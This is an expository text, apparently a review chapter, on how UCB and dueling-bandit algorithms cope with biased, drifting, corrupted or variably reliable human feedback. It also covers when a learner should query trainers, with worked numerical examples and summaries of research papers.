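Comparisons have no built-in statistical advantage. In the writing example, by the same standard as before, it takes about 92 accurate presses to distinguish styles A and B, 46 for each style. It takes about 96 accurate comparisons, and the user has to read two drafts for each. Comparisons are the better choice only if people make them faster or more accurately.

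Comparisons should be more accurate than separate ratings when an error affects both drafts equally. If the user is in a strict mood, they judge both drafts more harshly and the comparison stays the same. But comparing drafts doesn't remove a bias towards one style. Suppose compliments make style C seem good 76% of the time, compared with 70% for style A. If the user picks whichever draft seems good, and picks at random when both or neither do, C wins 53% of its duels with A, and a dueling learner settles on the wrong style just as UCB1 would.

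*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* gives a mathematical case for comparisons. It considers raters whose average ratings put the options in the right order but distort the differences between them. In its main example, true values run from 0 to 1 and the average rating is the square of the true value. Options worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which are much harder to tell apart.

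The paper proves that, in the worst case, the loss from learning with such ratings shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of ratings. This is as slow as in the earlier herding example. With comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. These results are for a learner that works from a fixed set of data and prefers options it is sure about, so they don't directly apply to UCB.

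The effect of this bias depends on the kind of distortion. Squaring moves low values closer together and high values further apart. For example, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81. A learner whose best options all have high values might therefore lose nothing from the bias. The limit for comparisons also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of values, because the learner gains little information from lopsided comparisons.

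The argument depends on ratings being biased and comparisons being unbiased. When the paper gives both the same bias, ratings need fewer samples than comparisons for two options whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1, unless the ratings are extremely noisy. The paper concludes that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people make them with less bias. This is plausible, and the paper cites experiments in which people chose accurately among a few options, but the theorems can't establish it.

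By contrast, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* that preferences carry less information than scores and may also be biased. In their system, a person watches a whole attempt at a task and grades it from 0 to K − 1. The probability of each grade depends on features of the attempt. An optimistic algorithm estimates these probabilities, adds a bonus to the expected grade and chooses how to act next. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of attempts.

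Grades can show that two attempts were both poor, which a comparison can't. But grades have a similar problem with extreme values. The bonus in the proof contains a factor of e^(8B), where B limits how strongly the features affect the grades. Even with B = 1, that factor is nearly 3,000, so the researchers used a much smaller bonus in their experiments. They tested the algorithm only on simulated grid worlds and assumed that each action's effect on the situation was known in advance. They showed that a learner can use grades efficiently if people grade as the model assumes, but they provided no evidence that people grade that way.

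Neither paper had the same people both score and compare the same options, with the true reward known. Until someone runs such a test for a particular task, the safest choice is the form of feedback whose likely errors do the least harm in that task. Comparisons suit users whose standards vary from day to day, while scores are more useful when the learner must check whether any option is good enough.

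### Stretching a few comparisons further

RUCB needs many duels for each pair, and people tire of answering questions. Wang, Sun and Li, in *Preference is More than Comparisons*, reduce the number of duels by also counting evidence from similar pairs. For example, if a user prefers a short draft to a formal one, their method can treat this as partial evidence about another short draft and another formal one. The method includes this evidence in the confidence bounds, then chooses the next pair with an ordinary dueling algorithm such as RUCB.

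This avoids a fixed formula for people's values, such as the Bradley–Terry model, so it can allow for circular preferences. It still depends on the similarities being real. After the 500 duels in the earlier example, the trainer had compared styles B and C only 50 times, and the bonus for that pair was 0.25. If the assistant pooled these duels with 150 related ones, the bonus would fall to about 0.13. But if the win rate in the related duels were 0.20 too high, the pooled average would be 0.15 too high, and the smaller bonus would not cover that error.

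Wang and colleagues' regret analysis contains the same trade-off between how much feedback is added and how closely it relates to the original pair. Their algorithms were competitive with existing methods on benchmarks for recommendation, choosing between conflicting goals, and improving language model responses. The added feedback is most useful early on, when a pair has few duels of its own.

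## How can UCB cope with trainers who drift, are biased or are dishonest?

RUCB and UCB1 assume that a trainer's answers follow fixed probabilities. Real trainers change their minds and sometimes report falsely, and some are less reliable than others. UCB can allow for each of these problems by changing how it averages feedback or by increasing its bonus. These changes add exploration, and most of them require the designer to know something about the trainer in advance.

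### Forgetting old feedback

Suppose style A satisfies the user 70% of the time and style B 50% over the first 5,000 drafts. The user then moves to a company where short emails seem rude, and style A's rate drops to 30%, so style B is now the best. UCB1 reacts slowly because style A's average includes about 4,600 old drafts. If the user's presses match the true rates before and after the move, UCB1 still chooses style A for about 2,900 of the next 5,000 drafts.

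Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two versions of UCB that forget. *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the last τ rounds. Once the window is full, an arm with n pulls and an average of x̄ inside the window has the index

x̄ + √(ξ ln τ / n)

where ξ sets the level of caution, and ξ = 2 gives a bonus like UCB1's. *Discounted UCB* forgets gradually. It gives a report from s rounds ago a weight of γˢ, with γ slightly below 1, and uses these weights for both the average and the number of pulls. With γ = 0.9975, a press from 277 rounds ago counts half as much as a new one.

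In both versions, when the learner neglects an arm, its pull count shrinks and its bonus grows until the learner tries it again. These retests let the learner notice changes, but it also has to keep retesting bad arms when nothing has changed. The table gives rough estimates of the writing assistant's regret with ξ = 2, measured against the best style at each moment.

| Window | Regret over 10,000 rounds if nothing changes | Regret in the 5,000 rounds after style A gets worse |
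|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 1,060 | 380 |
| 1,000 rounds | 470 | 250 |
| 3,000 rounds | 250 | 260 |
| No window (UCB1) | 109 | 610 |

A window of 100 rounds contains too few drafts to tell the styles apart, so the assistant does badly in both cases. With a window of 1,000, it recovers quickly from the change. But if nothing changes, it still uses styles B and C for about 200 of every 1,000 drafts, however long it runs.

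Garivier and Moulines's upper bound contains both costs. Apart from smaller terms, the expected number of times that sliding-window UCB pulls an arm while another arm is better is at most

(4ξ / gap²) × (T ln τ / τ) + τ × Υ

where Υ is the number of changes and the gap is the arm's smallest gap at any time when it isn't the best. The first term is the cost of forgetting, because the learner has to rule out the arm again in each of the T/τ windows. The second term allows for up to τ bad rounds after each change, until the old reports have left the window.

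To balance the two terms, Garivier and Moulines set τ to 2√(T ln T / Υ), which is about 600 for one change in 10,000 rounds. Regret then grows no faster than about √(Υ × T × ln T). The designer has to know the number of rounds and roughly how many changes to expect. If there are no changes, the best window covers the whole run, and the algorithm is ordinary UCB. If changes occur at a constant rate, the bound grows linearly even with a well-chosen window.

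No algorithm can avoid the trade-off between regret on stable problems and regret on changing ones. Garivier and Moulines prove that if a learner has regret R on a problem without changes, its regret on some version with changes is at least of order T/R. UCB's regret without changes grows as ln T, so with changes it can reach the order of T / ln T, which is almost linear. The best compromise is regret of order √T in both cases. UCB does well on stable problems because it rarely tries bad arms, but for the same reason it can take a long time to detect that a bad arm has become the best.

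UCB can also detect an improvement quickly. In one of their simulations, one arm's success rate jumped from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. UCB1 found the improved arm quickly because it had tried that arm only a few times, so the arm's bonus was still large. After the success rate fell, UCB1 took a very long time to stop favoring the arm. Both forgetting versions adapted faster overall, though the researchers had tuned them to the length of the run and the number of changes.

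Forgetting also helps when the user becomes stricter about every style. UCB1 would compare style A's recent, harsh scores with style B's old, generous ones, while a window uses only recent scores for both. But a window can't correct a contrast effect, because the effect changes from one draft to the next.

### Allowing for a limited number of false reports

Forgetting a few false reports may take too long, and the learner would lose honest reports as well. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study rewards that mostly come from fixed distributions but that someone occasionally alters. Their examples include fake reviews and a restaurant that gets worse ratings during construction work next door. They add up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, and call the limit on this sum the *corruption budget*, C. With yes/no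 presses, C therefore limits the number of false presses.

Lykouris and colleagues point out that even a little corruption can mislead standard UCB into linear regret. The simplest defence is a larger bonus. If false reports can change the total of an arm's n scores by at most C, they can move its average by at most C/n. Adding this amount to the bonus gives the index

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n) + C/n

The square-root term allows for random noise and the C/n term allows for false reports, so the index is as likely to exceed the arm's true mean as it was without corruption.

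Suppose C is 50 and the assistant has written 200 drafts in style A. Style A's average could be off by as much as 50/200 = 0.25, so its true rate of 0.70 could appear as 0.45, below style B's 0.50. After 1,000 drafts in style A, the average could be off by at most 0.05. The extra bonus keeps the assistant from giving up on style A before enough honest presses have arrived.

This protection increases regret even if every press is honest. In 10,000 rounds, style B's bonus shrinks to half the gap after about 2,750 pulls, compared with 1,840 for UCB1. If every average equals its mean, the regret is about 240 satisfying replies instead of 109. In general, the extra term adds regret of at most the order of C for each worse arm. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) uses the same kind of bonus for arms with similar neighbours, such as brightness levels, and lists as a weakness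 that the regret bound is the same whether or not anyone has corrupted the rewards.

The designer also has to know C, or at least an upper limit on it. If the true number of false presses is higher, the guarantee no longer holds.

Lykouris and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that doesn't need to know C. It runs several copies of a UCB-like method that drops an arm once it is clearly worse than another. Each slower copy handles a smaller random share of the rounds. If a copy handles one round in 50, only about one in 50 false reports reaches it, so its data contain very few of them. When a slow copy drops an arm, the faster copies drop it too.

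The regret bound for this algorithm grows in proportion to both C and the number of arms. With honest feedback, the bound is worse than UCB's only by a logarithmic factor. An algorithm with logarithmic regret on honest feedback provably can't, in general, do better than linear dependence on C. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents another algorithm that doesn't need to know C and tolerates a significant amount of corruption with almost no loss of performance.

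*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) does the same for comparisons. Its algorithm's regret rises gradually with the amount of corruption, and is essentially as low as possible when there is none. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2025) covers duels in which the best option depends on context, and reports that its algorithm did better than leading dueling methods under several kinds of false feedback.

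A corruption budget is useful only if the share of reports that are false shrinks over time. When compliments raise style C's rate of "good" from 0.40 to 0.76, they add an average of 0.36 false presses per draft. That makes 360 false presses after 1,000 drafts and 3,600 after 10,000, so the corruption per draft, C/n, stays at 0.36. With a bonus that never falls below 0.36, UCB can't separate styles whose true rates differ by 0.2 or 0.3.

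### Errors that fade as the trainer gains experience

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves that it may help the learner very little if people make fewer mistakes as they learn what they like. In the paper's setting, the learner can continuously adjust d features of an option, such as a draft's length and formality. The user compares two options in each round, and their satisfaction has a single rounded peak.

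In round t, the user may misjudge the difference in value between the two options by up to a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the largest possible error in round 10,000 is 1% of the largest in round 1. The errors add up to a total, C, of at most the order of T^ρ. Cheng and colleagues prove that any learner's regret must, on some problems, be at least of the order of

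d × max(√T, C)

This holds even if the learner knows how fast the errors fade. It is of the same order as earlier lower bounds for errors that needn't fade, although those apply to somewhat different problems.

Their proof begins with an easier case in which the user gives scores. Suppose there is one slider, which can move from −0.1 to 0.1, and the user's favourite setting, θ, is at one end or the other. A setting a is worth θa − a²/2. If the user's scores leave out the θa term, they average −a²/2 whichever end the user prefers. The error is never more than 0.01, but the learner can't tell which end is the favourite. Its best compromise is to leave the slider at 0, which loses 0.005 per round in either case.

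With ρ = 0.5 and a constant of 1, the model allows errors of 0.01 even in round 10,000. Errors of this size in all 10,000 rounds add up to at most 100, and the learner loses at least 50 with one of the two users. Small errors can therefore hide a loss about as large as their total, even if the allowed errors shrink over time, as long as those allowed at the end are still large enough.

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, RoSMID, uses gradient steps instead of a confidence bonus, because calculating an index for every possible slider setting would be impractical. In each round, it shows the trainer the current option beside one that differs in a random direction, then uses the answer to adjust the current option slightly. Over many rounds, these adjustments tend to move the option towards the peak. If the designer knows ρ, RoSMID can take smaller steps when the errors are larger, and its regret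 then matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors.

RoSMID can also work without knowing C, and even if the errors don't fade. The designer chooses a number α from ½ up to 1, and larger values mean smaller steps. Ignoring d and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

T^α + T^((1−α)/2) × C + C

With α = ½, the first term is √T, but C is multiplied by T^(1/4), which is 10 after 10,000 rounds. Regret stays sublinear as long as C grows more slowly than T^(3/4). Setting α to ¾ raises that limit to T^(7/8), but on some problems the regret with perfectly accurate feedback is then at least of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 100 after 10,000 rounds.

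Cheng and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for RoSMID, but say it is unclear whether UCB-type methods with larger bonuses must make it too when comparing options by their features. They also leave open whether any algorithm for their setting can achieve regret of order d√T + dC when errors don't fade.

In simulations with five features and 100,000 rounds, RoSMID did best when it wasn't given the error rate. Sparring, which uses two ordinary learners, came close despite having no guarantee in this setting. Each result is an average of five runs with simulated users. Cheng and colleagues base the idea that errors fade over time on behavioural studies, but a user who gets bored after 1,000 comparisons might make more errors.

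### Evaluators with different error rates

When many people give feedback, some are more reliable than others. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, give each evaluator a number η, the probability that they report the true result of a comparison. Evaluators arrive one at a time, in any order. If arm i truly beats arm j with probability p, an evaluator reports that i won with probability

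ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

This is the random-flip model with an error rate of 1 − η, except that the rate differs between people and may exceed one half. If the learner knows η, it can solve for p. The table shows three evaluators comparing styles A and B when A truly wins 60% of the time.

| Evaluator | η | Reported win rate of A | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.9 | 58% | 60% |
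| Contrary | 0.2 | 44% | 60% |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 50% | Unknown |

If each evaluator judges equally many pairs, pooling their raw answers gives style A a win rate of only 50.7%. Tang and colleagues instead combine the reported rates, r, with the formula

p̂ = Σ (2η − 1)(r − (1 − η)) / Σ (2η − 1)²

where the sums run over the evaluators. The guessing evaluator gets a weight of zero. The contrary evaluator gets a negative weight, which reverses their answers, and the estimate comes out at exactly 60%.

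The algorithm adds a confidence bonus to each estimated win rate and averages the results for each arm, which gives an optimistic Borda score. It then shows the pair of arms with the highest total. For N comparisons by each evaluator, the bonus on a win rate is

√(α ln t / N) × Σ |2η − 1| / Σ (2η − 1)²

where α sets the level of caution. With only the reliable evaluator, the last factor is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25. Adding the contrary evaluator raises it to 1.4, although the learner now has twice as much data. The formula adds up the two evaluators' uncertainties as if both were unlucky in the same direction, so it is cautious.

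The proved limit on total regret is of the order of √(B × T × ln T) / Γ, where B is the number of different bias levels and Γ is the average of (2η − 1)². Γ is 1 for perfect evaluators and 1/3 for the three evaluators in the table, which makes this part of the limit three times as large for those three.

If the learner doesn't know η, it has to estimate η and the win rates together. Given estimated win rates, it can work out how often each evaluator agrees with them. For example, if style A's win rate is 0.6 and an evaluator reports 0.58, then

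η = (0.58 + 0.6 − 1) / (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.9

The algorithm alternates between updating the win rates with η fixed and updating η with the win rates fixed. This is called *block coordinate descent*. The algorithm uses all the pairs an evaluator has judged and keeps each new η close to a starting estimate, because pairs with win rates near 50% give little information about an evaluator.

The reports alone can't determine both η and p. An evaluator's reported rate minus ½ equals (2η − 1)(p − ½), so the learner can estimate only this product. A rate of 58% fits η = 0.9 and p = 0.6, but it also fits η = 0.1 and p = 0.4, in which case style B is better. Adding evaluators doesn't help if every η could instead be 1 − η. To choose between these cases, the learner needs outside information, such as a reason to believe that most evaluators are right more often than wrong.

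Tang and colleagues prove that regret with unknown bias has the same order as before, plus an error term. This term depends on how often the approximate confidence bounds fail, so regret still depends on how well the algorithm estimates η. In their experiments, the two algorithms reduced regret by up to 86.9% compared with other methods. The reduction was larger when evaluators were more biased and when the arms were more alike.

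Like the random-flip model, this one can't describe favouritism, such as a trainer's tendency to overrate compliments. Correcting favouritism requires a different assumption. *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2022) considers loan applicants from groups that receive biased scores. It assumes that the groups' true average rewards are equal, so the learner can treat a difference between the groups' average scores as bias and subtract it. If the true averages differ, this correction removes a real difference. The algorithm's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3).

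### Several imperfect sources at once

Asking several people to judge the same comparison reduces noise, but not any bias they share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much extra sources can help. In each round, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the correct ones, but the differences must add up to no more than ω per source over T rounds. The learner's actions also change the situation it faces next.

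When the learner knows how its actions change the situation, their algorithm's regret is at most of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order than the larger of the two terms. If the learner has to discover these effects, it incurs additional regret that more sources can't reduce.

For 10,000 rounds, the first term is 100 with one source, 20 with 25 sources and 10 with 100 sources. If ω is 20, going beyond 25 sources helps little. But an ω of 20 allows an average error of only 0.2 percentage points per comparison. Sources that are off by two percentage points every time have an ω of 200, and in the worst case even an unlimited number of them can't bring the regret below the order of 200.

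The lower bound for ω comes from a case with two options, where one is slightly better, by ω/T, but every source prefers each option half the time. The sources stay within their budgets, but their answers don't show which option is better, however many sources there are. A learner that chooses each option half the time loses ω/2 in total.

Ignoring the errors can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a UCB-type learner that treats all the answers as unbiased has regret of order ω√T, up to a maximum of T. With ω = 20 and 10,000 rounds, that is 2,000, ignoring constant factors. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons that its model was still very uncertain about. False answers to those comparisons can do the most damage because the learner has little other data to correct them.

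The designer has to give the algorithm an upper limit on ω in advance. If the limit is too low, the only remaining guarantee is that regret can't exceed T. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M) as a default, because it doesn't change the order of the regret when the learner knows the effects of its actions. With 25 sources and 10,000 rounds, the default is 20. They prove these results but don't test the algorithm on people. They also assume a single correct set of preferences, so a source that sincerely prefers longer answers uses up its budget just as a careless one does.

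## When should the learner ask a trainer, and which one?

So far, most learners have received feedback on every pull, with no penalty for asking. But feedback takes people's time, and a user who has to rate every draft may stop using the assistant. If asking carries a penalty, the learner has to decide in each round both which arm to pull and whether to ask for feedback.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit problem in which the learner earns the reward of every pull but sees it only if it asks, and each question subtracts c from its total reward. Regret then includes these deductions. Suppose each question annoys the user as much as losing 0.1 satisfying replies. Over 10,000 drafts, UCB1 would lose about 109 replies by using worse styles and the equivalent of another 1,000 by asking every time. An assistant that asks for feedback on 50 drafts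 in each style, then uses only the style that scored best, would lose 25 replies during the trial and the equivalent of 15 by asking. It also has about a 2% chance of settling on style B, which adds roughly 40 replies to the expected loss.

The learner can't use optimism to decide when to ask, because pulling an arm and asking always earns c less than pulling the same arm without asking, however good the arm might be. Valuing one question at a time doesn't work either. A single answer rarely changes which arm looks best, so the learner would stop asking too early, even if 50 more answers could change it.

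Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many questions in a row it would take to change which option the learner rates best. The learner keeps asking while the total fee for those questions is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it was more robust to different fees than the other rules.

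Fees also increase worst-case regret. Distinguishing two arms with gap g takes about 1/g² pulls of the worse arm, which lose about 1/g in total without fees and about c/g² with them. Ignoring the difference loses up to g × T over T rounds. At the gap where distinguishing the arms loses as much as ignoring the difference, regret is of order √T without fees and T^(2/3) with them. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, that is 1,000 without fees and 10,000 with them.

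### The hidden utility bandit

In Krueger and colleagues' problem, the learner buys the reward itself. Freedman and colleagues study a learner that can only buy opinions, from trainers who differ in reliability and price. Their *hidden utility bandit* has three main parts:

- Items, each with a fixed true reward (its "utility") that the learner never sees.
- Arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities.
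- Trainers, each with a known rationality β and a known fee.

In each step, the learner either pulls an arm or asks a trainer. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and earns that item's hidden reward. If it asks, it pays the fee, and the trainer compares two randomly chosen items according to the Boltzmann model. The learner tries to maximize its total reward minus fees, with later rewards counting for less. Even when the fee is zero, asking uses up a step in which the learner could have earned a reward.

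In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student. Each recommendation produces one paper, whose relevance depends on its category.

| Conference | Application (relevance 8) | Benchmark (5) | Theory (1) | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

The system has neither the percentages nor the relevance scores. It can learn the percentages by recommending conferences, but to learn about relevance it has to ask one of three professors. Professor 1 has a rationality of 0 and answers at random. Professor 2 has a rationality of 0.01 and prefers Application to Benchmark papers 50.7% of the time. Professor 3 has a rationality of 50 and almost never makes a mistake.

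Professor 3 may not be the best trainer to ask, because perfect answers reveal only the order of the categories. If Application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, the order would be the same, but ICML would be the best conference, with 5.2 against ICLR's 5.0. A trainer who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the size of a difference, because mistakes are more common when two items are close. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less rational trainer is often more informative for this reason. Their method picks the trainer whose next answer should most improve the learner's estimates, without considering fees or later questions.

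Freedman and colleagues suggest that Professor 2 could sometimes be more useful than Professor 3 in this way. However, Professor 2's rationality is 0.01, so this would take far too many answers. Professor 2 prefers Application papers 50.7% of the time if their relevance is 8 and 50.2% of the time if it is 6. Telling these rates apart takes about 40,000 answers, by the earlier standard of two standard errors. For a professor with a rationality of 0.5, the rates would be 82% and 62%, and about 20 answers would be enough.

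The order alone can be enough to make a good choice. If all scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely at first, learning the order changes the expected scores to 7.5, 5 and 2.5. Combining these with the percentages gives ICLR the highest expected relevance, at 6.5.

### Planning with Active Teacher Selection

Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a probability for every combination of item rewards and arm percentages that it considers possible. It chooses each step by *tree search*, which simulates many possible futures:

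1. It draws a possible world from its current beliefs.
2. It simulates a sequence of pulls and questions in that world, updating its simulated beliefs after each result.
3. At the end of the sequence, it estimates the remaining reward by assuming that it will always pull the arm that then looks best.
4. After many simulations, it takes the first step with the highest average reward, updates its real beliefs and starts again.

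A question is worth asking if the simulated answers lead to better pulls often enough to make up for the lost step and the fee. The simulations account for what several questions can achieve together, which Barnett and colleagues' method can't do. With enough simulations, the chosen step approaches the best one given the learner's beliefs. Freedman and colleagues give no bound on regret for a realistic amount of computation.

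ATS needs to know each trainer's rationality, which it can estimate by having the trainers compare the same two items repeatedly. If a trainer picks the worse item with probability P, then

ln(1/P − 1) = β × (difference in reward)

Suppose one trainer picks the better of two items 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time. The natural logs of their odds of picking the better item are about 1 and 2, so the second trainer's rationality, β, is twice the first's. The learner can calculate β itself only if it knows which item is better and how much the two rewards differ.

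In a test with two trainers whose true values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate. The typical error is about 0.25, which is small enough to tell a good trainer from a poor one but too large to measure how poor the second one is.

### How many questions are enough?

Freedman and colleagues also give upper and lower limits on the number of questions, but both formulas appear to contain mistakes. Suppose the learner needs r correct answers and each answer is correct with probability p. For confidence κ, the paper gives an upper limit of

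r(1 − p) / (pκ)

With r = 100, p = 0.73 and κ = 0.95, the limit is 39 questions, which can't provide 100 correct answers. The formula counts only wrong answers, and it falls when the learner demands more confidence. The inequality used in the proof actually gives

r + r(1 − p) / (p(1 − κ))

which is about 840 questions. The average number needed is only 137, so even the corrected limit is loose.

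The lower limit is the number of questions needed to get at least one correct answer about every pair of items. For the same p and κ, the printed formula gives a negative number, but a direct calculation gives three questions per pair for 95% confidence in each pair. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so three items need about 9 questions and 100 items need about 15,000.

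### What the simulations found

Freedman and colleagues tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. They compared it with random and fixed-schedule baselines. The random baselines picked at random from all actions or only from conferences. The fixed-schedule baselines explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the relevance scores from one professor's answers, and then always recommended the conference that looked best.

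ATS earned the most reward and estimated the relevance scores most accurately. Both ATS and the fixed schedules recommended the best conference about twice as often as random recommendations did. ATS asked fewer questions at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout the run. In Krueger and colleagues' problem, by contrast, the best strategy is to stop asking permanently, because a learner that doesn't ask learns nothing new. In the conference problem, the learner keeps learning about the percentages from its recommendations, so a question can become worthwhile later.

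The comparison was unfair to the fixed schedules, because they relied on Professor 2 while ATS could ask Professor 3. It is also unclear how the fixed schedules did so well, since Professor 2 is right only 52% of the time even when the scores differ by 7. Another comparison gives clearer evidence that choosing the trainer matters. When ATS chose when to ask but got a random professor each time, it earned less and usually failed to find the best conference.

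### Testing vaccines

Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, with expected rewards of 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0. The items are the patient's possible outcomes, which are no symptoms (worth 8), a cough (3) or a fever (0.5). Three kinds of test take the place of trainers.

| Test | Rationality | Fee in the simulation | Estimated real price |
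|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 0.006 | $1.20 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | 0.21 | $42 |
| RT-PCR | 2.54 | 0.31 | $62 |

ATS identified vaccine A as the best with few tests. The fixed schedules also identified it but ran too many tests. A baseline that assigned the three options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS, although it never learned which vaccine was best.

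Each test here uses up a step in which the learner could have chosen an option, and this loses it more points than the fee does. Even a random choice earns 6.1 points on average, about 20 times the highest fee. Choosing between cheap and accurate tests is also easier than the table suggests, because the cheapest test, the survey, is already quite accurate. With these values, the Boltzmann model makes the survey prefer "no symptoms" to "fever" 94% of the time. The case study therefore provides little evidence about when an expensive trainer is worth the money.

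### Small problems and shared values

ATS has to track every combination of rewards and percentages it considers possible, which works only for small problems. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximate beliefs for larger ones, such as those that use neural networks, but haven't tested them.

The model also assumes that all trainers share the same true rewards, so it treats a difference in taste as a mistake. If ratings of reliability are unfair to some groups, the learner may rarely ask trainers from those groups. The model assigns each trainer a single rationality, although someone may judge grammar well and legal advice badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many methods for choosing annotators make this assumption.

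There is little evidence from real people that choosing questions carefully helps. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on crowdsourced preferences. None did better with chosen questions than with random ones. None learned the rewards well either, and the paper's own method was designed for a single annotator.

### MixUCB: ask when the interval is wide

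ATS has to simulate the future to decide whether to ask. A simpler approach is to ask whenever the learner is too uncertain. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does this for contextual bandits in which a bad choice could be dangerous.

MixUCB finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB does, then calculates a lower confidence bound for the same arm. If the two bounds differ by at least a threshold Δ, an expert chooses the arm instead. Otherwise, the learner pulls the original arm.

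This limits how bad the learner's own choices can be. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and the chosen style's success rate is between 0.60 and 0.75. No other style has an upper bound above 0.75, so the chosen style is at most 0.15 worse than the best. In general, if the confidence bounds hold, any arm the learner pulls on its own is at most Δ worse than the best.

The expert can give three kinds of feedback. In Type I, the learner sees only which arm the expert chose. In Type II, it also sees the resulting reward. In Type III, the expert predicts the reward of every arm. The learner must learn from the expert's choices, or its intervals might never shrink and it would keep asking. For Types I and II, Su and colleagues prove that the number of questions is at most

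10 × max(1, b) × d / Δ²

where d is the number of features and b, the size of the confidence region, grows as d ln T. Halving the threshold therefore quadruples the limit. With six features, Δ = 0.2 and b = d ln T, the limit is more than 80,000 questions in a run of 10,000 rounds, so it is no help in planning such a run.

### When the expert is poor

Su and colleagues model the expert's choices in Types I and II with a Boltzmann model that has a rationality parameter α. If the best of three arms is worth 1, an expert with α = 5 loses at most 0.013 per choice on average. With α = 1, the loss can reach 0.42, not far below the 0.67 possible with random choice.

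The threshold should therefore be higher for a poor expert, so that the learner asks less often. It should also be higher when there are more features, and lower in longer runs. With the best threshold, regret is of order

(c × d² × T²)^(1/3)

where c is the expert's average loss per choice. This grows as T^(2/3), like the worst case with fees, and a fee can simply be added to c. MixUCB's limit is no worse than that of linear UCB if c is at most of order d/√T. With six features and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.06, ignoring constants.

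In simulations on artificial data with α = 1, MixUCB received less reward than linear UCB with Type I and II feedback, because it followed the expert's bad choices. Its own choices eventually became about as good as the best linear model's. With Type III feedback, for which the expert was perfect, MixUCB received more reward than linear UCB. It stopped querying the expert after about 100 rounds with Type I feedback and after fewer than 30 with the other types.

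Su and colleagues also used data on heart disease, medical images and a robot picking up food. MixUCB did better than linear UCB on these data sets, partly because a linear model predicted the rewards badly while the expert's choices were good. In the two medical data sets, the expert always gave the correct answer. None of the experiments involved real experts, and the guarantee on the learner's own choices doesn't hold when the linear model is wrong.

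Because the Boltzmann model doesn't allow for bias, MixUCB would treat a doctor's attachment to an outdated treatment as evidence about the rewards and could become confident in the wrong arm.

### Asking when the choice is nearly random

Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, measure uncertainty by how evenly the learner spreads its choices. If it would pull arm a with probability π(a), its *entropy* is

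H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The learner asks a trainer when H, the entropy of its choice probabilities, exceeds a threshold λ. If the writing assistant would choose each of its three styles with equal probability, H is 1.10. If it would choose one style 90% of the time and the others 5% each, H is 0.39. With λ = 0.7, it would ask only in the first case.

Entropy is easy to calculate for any learner that chooses at random, but it doesn't measure how much evidence the learner has. A learner that abandoned style A after one bad draft could have low entropy and never ask a trainer. Ordinary UCB makes no random choices, so its entropy is always zero unless a designer first turns its indices into probabilities.

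The expert can either choose the arm or penalize the learner for choosing an arm that the expert doesn't recommend. Seraj and colleagues tested both methods on three data sets in which the learner must pick a correct label for each example. The simulated expert recommended correct labels with probability q and random ones otherwise. The best versions had lower regret than the same learner without help, although they asked for help in only 0.6% to 8% of rounds.

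A more accurate expert sometimes made the results worse. The table shows the regret of PPO, a neural-network method, on the Delicious data set.

| Expert's accuracy (q) | Expert chooses the arm | Expert penalizes bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 111 | 101 |
| 40% | 134 | 119 |
| 60% | 175 | 127 |
| 80% | 137 | 140 |

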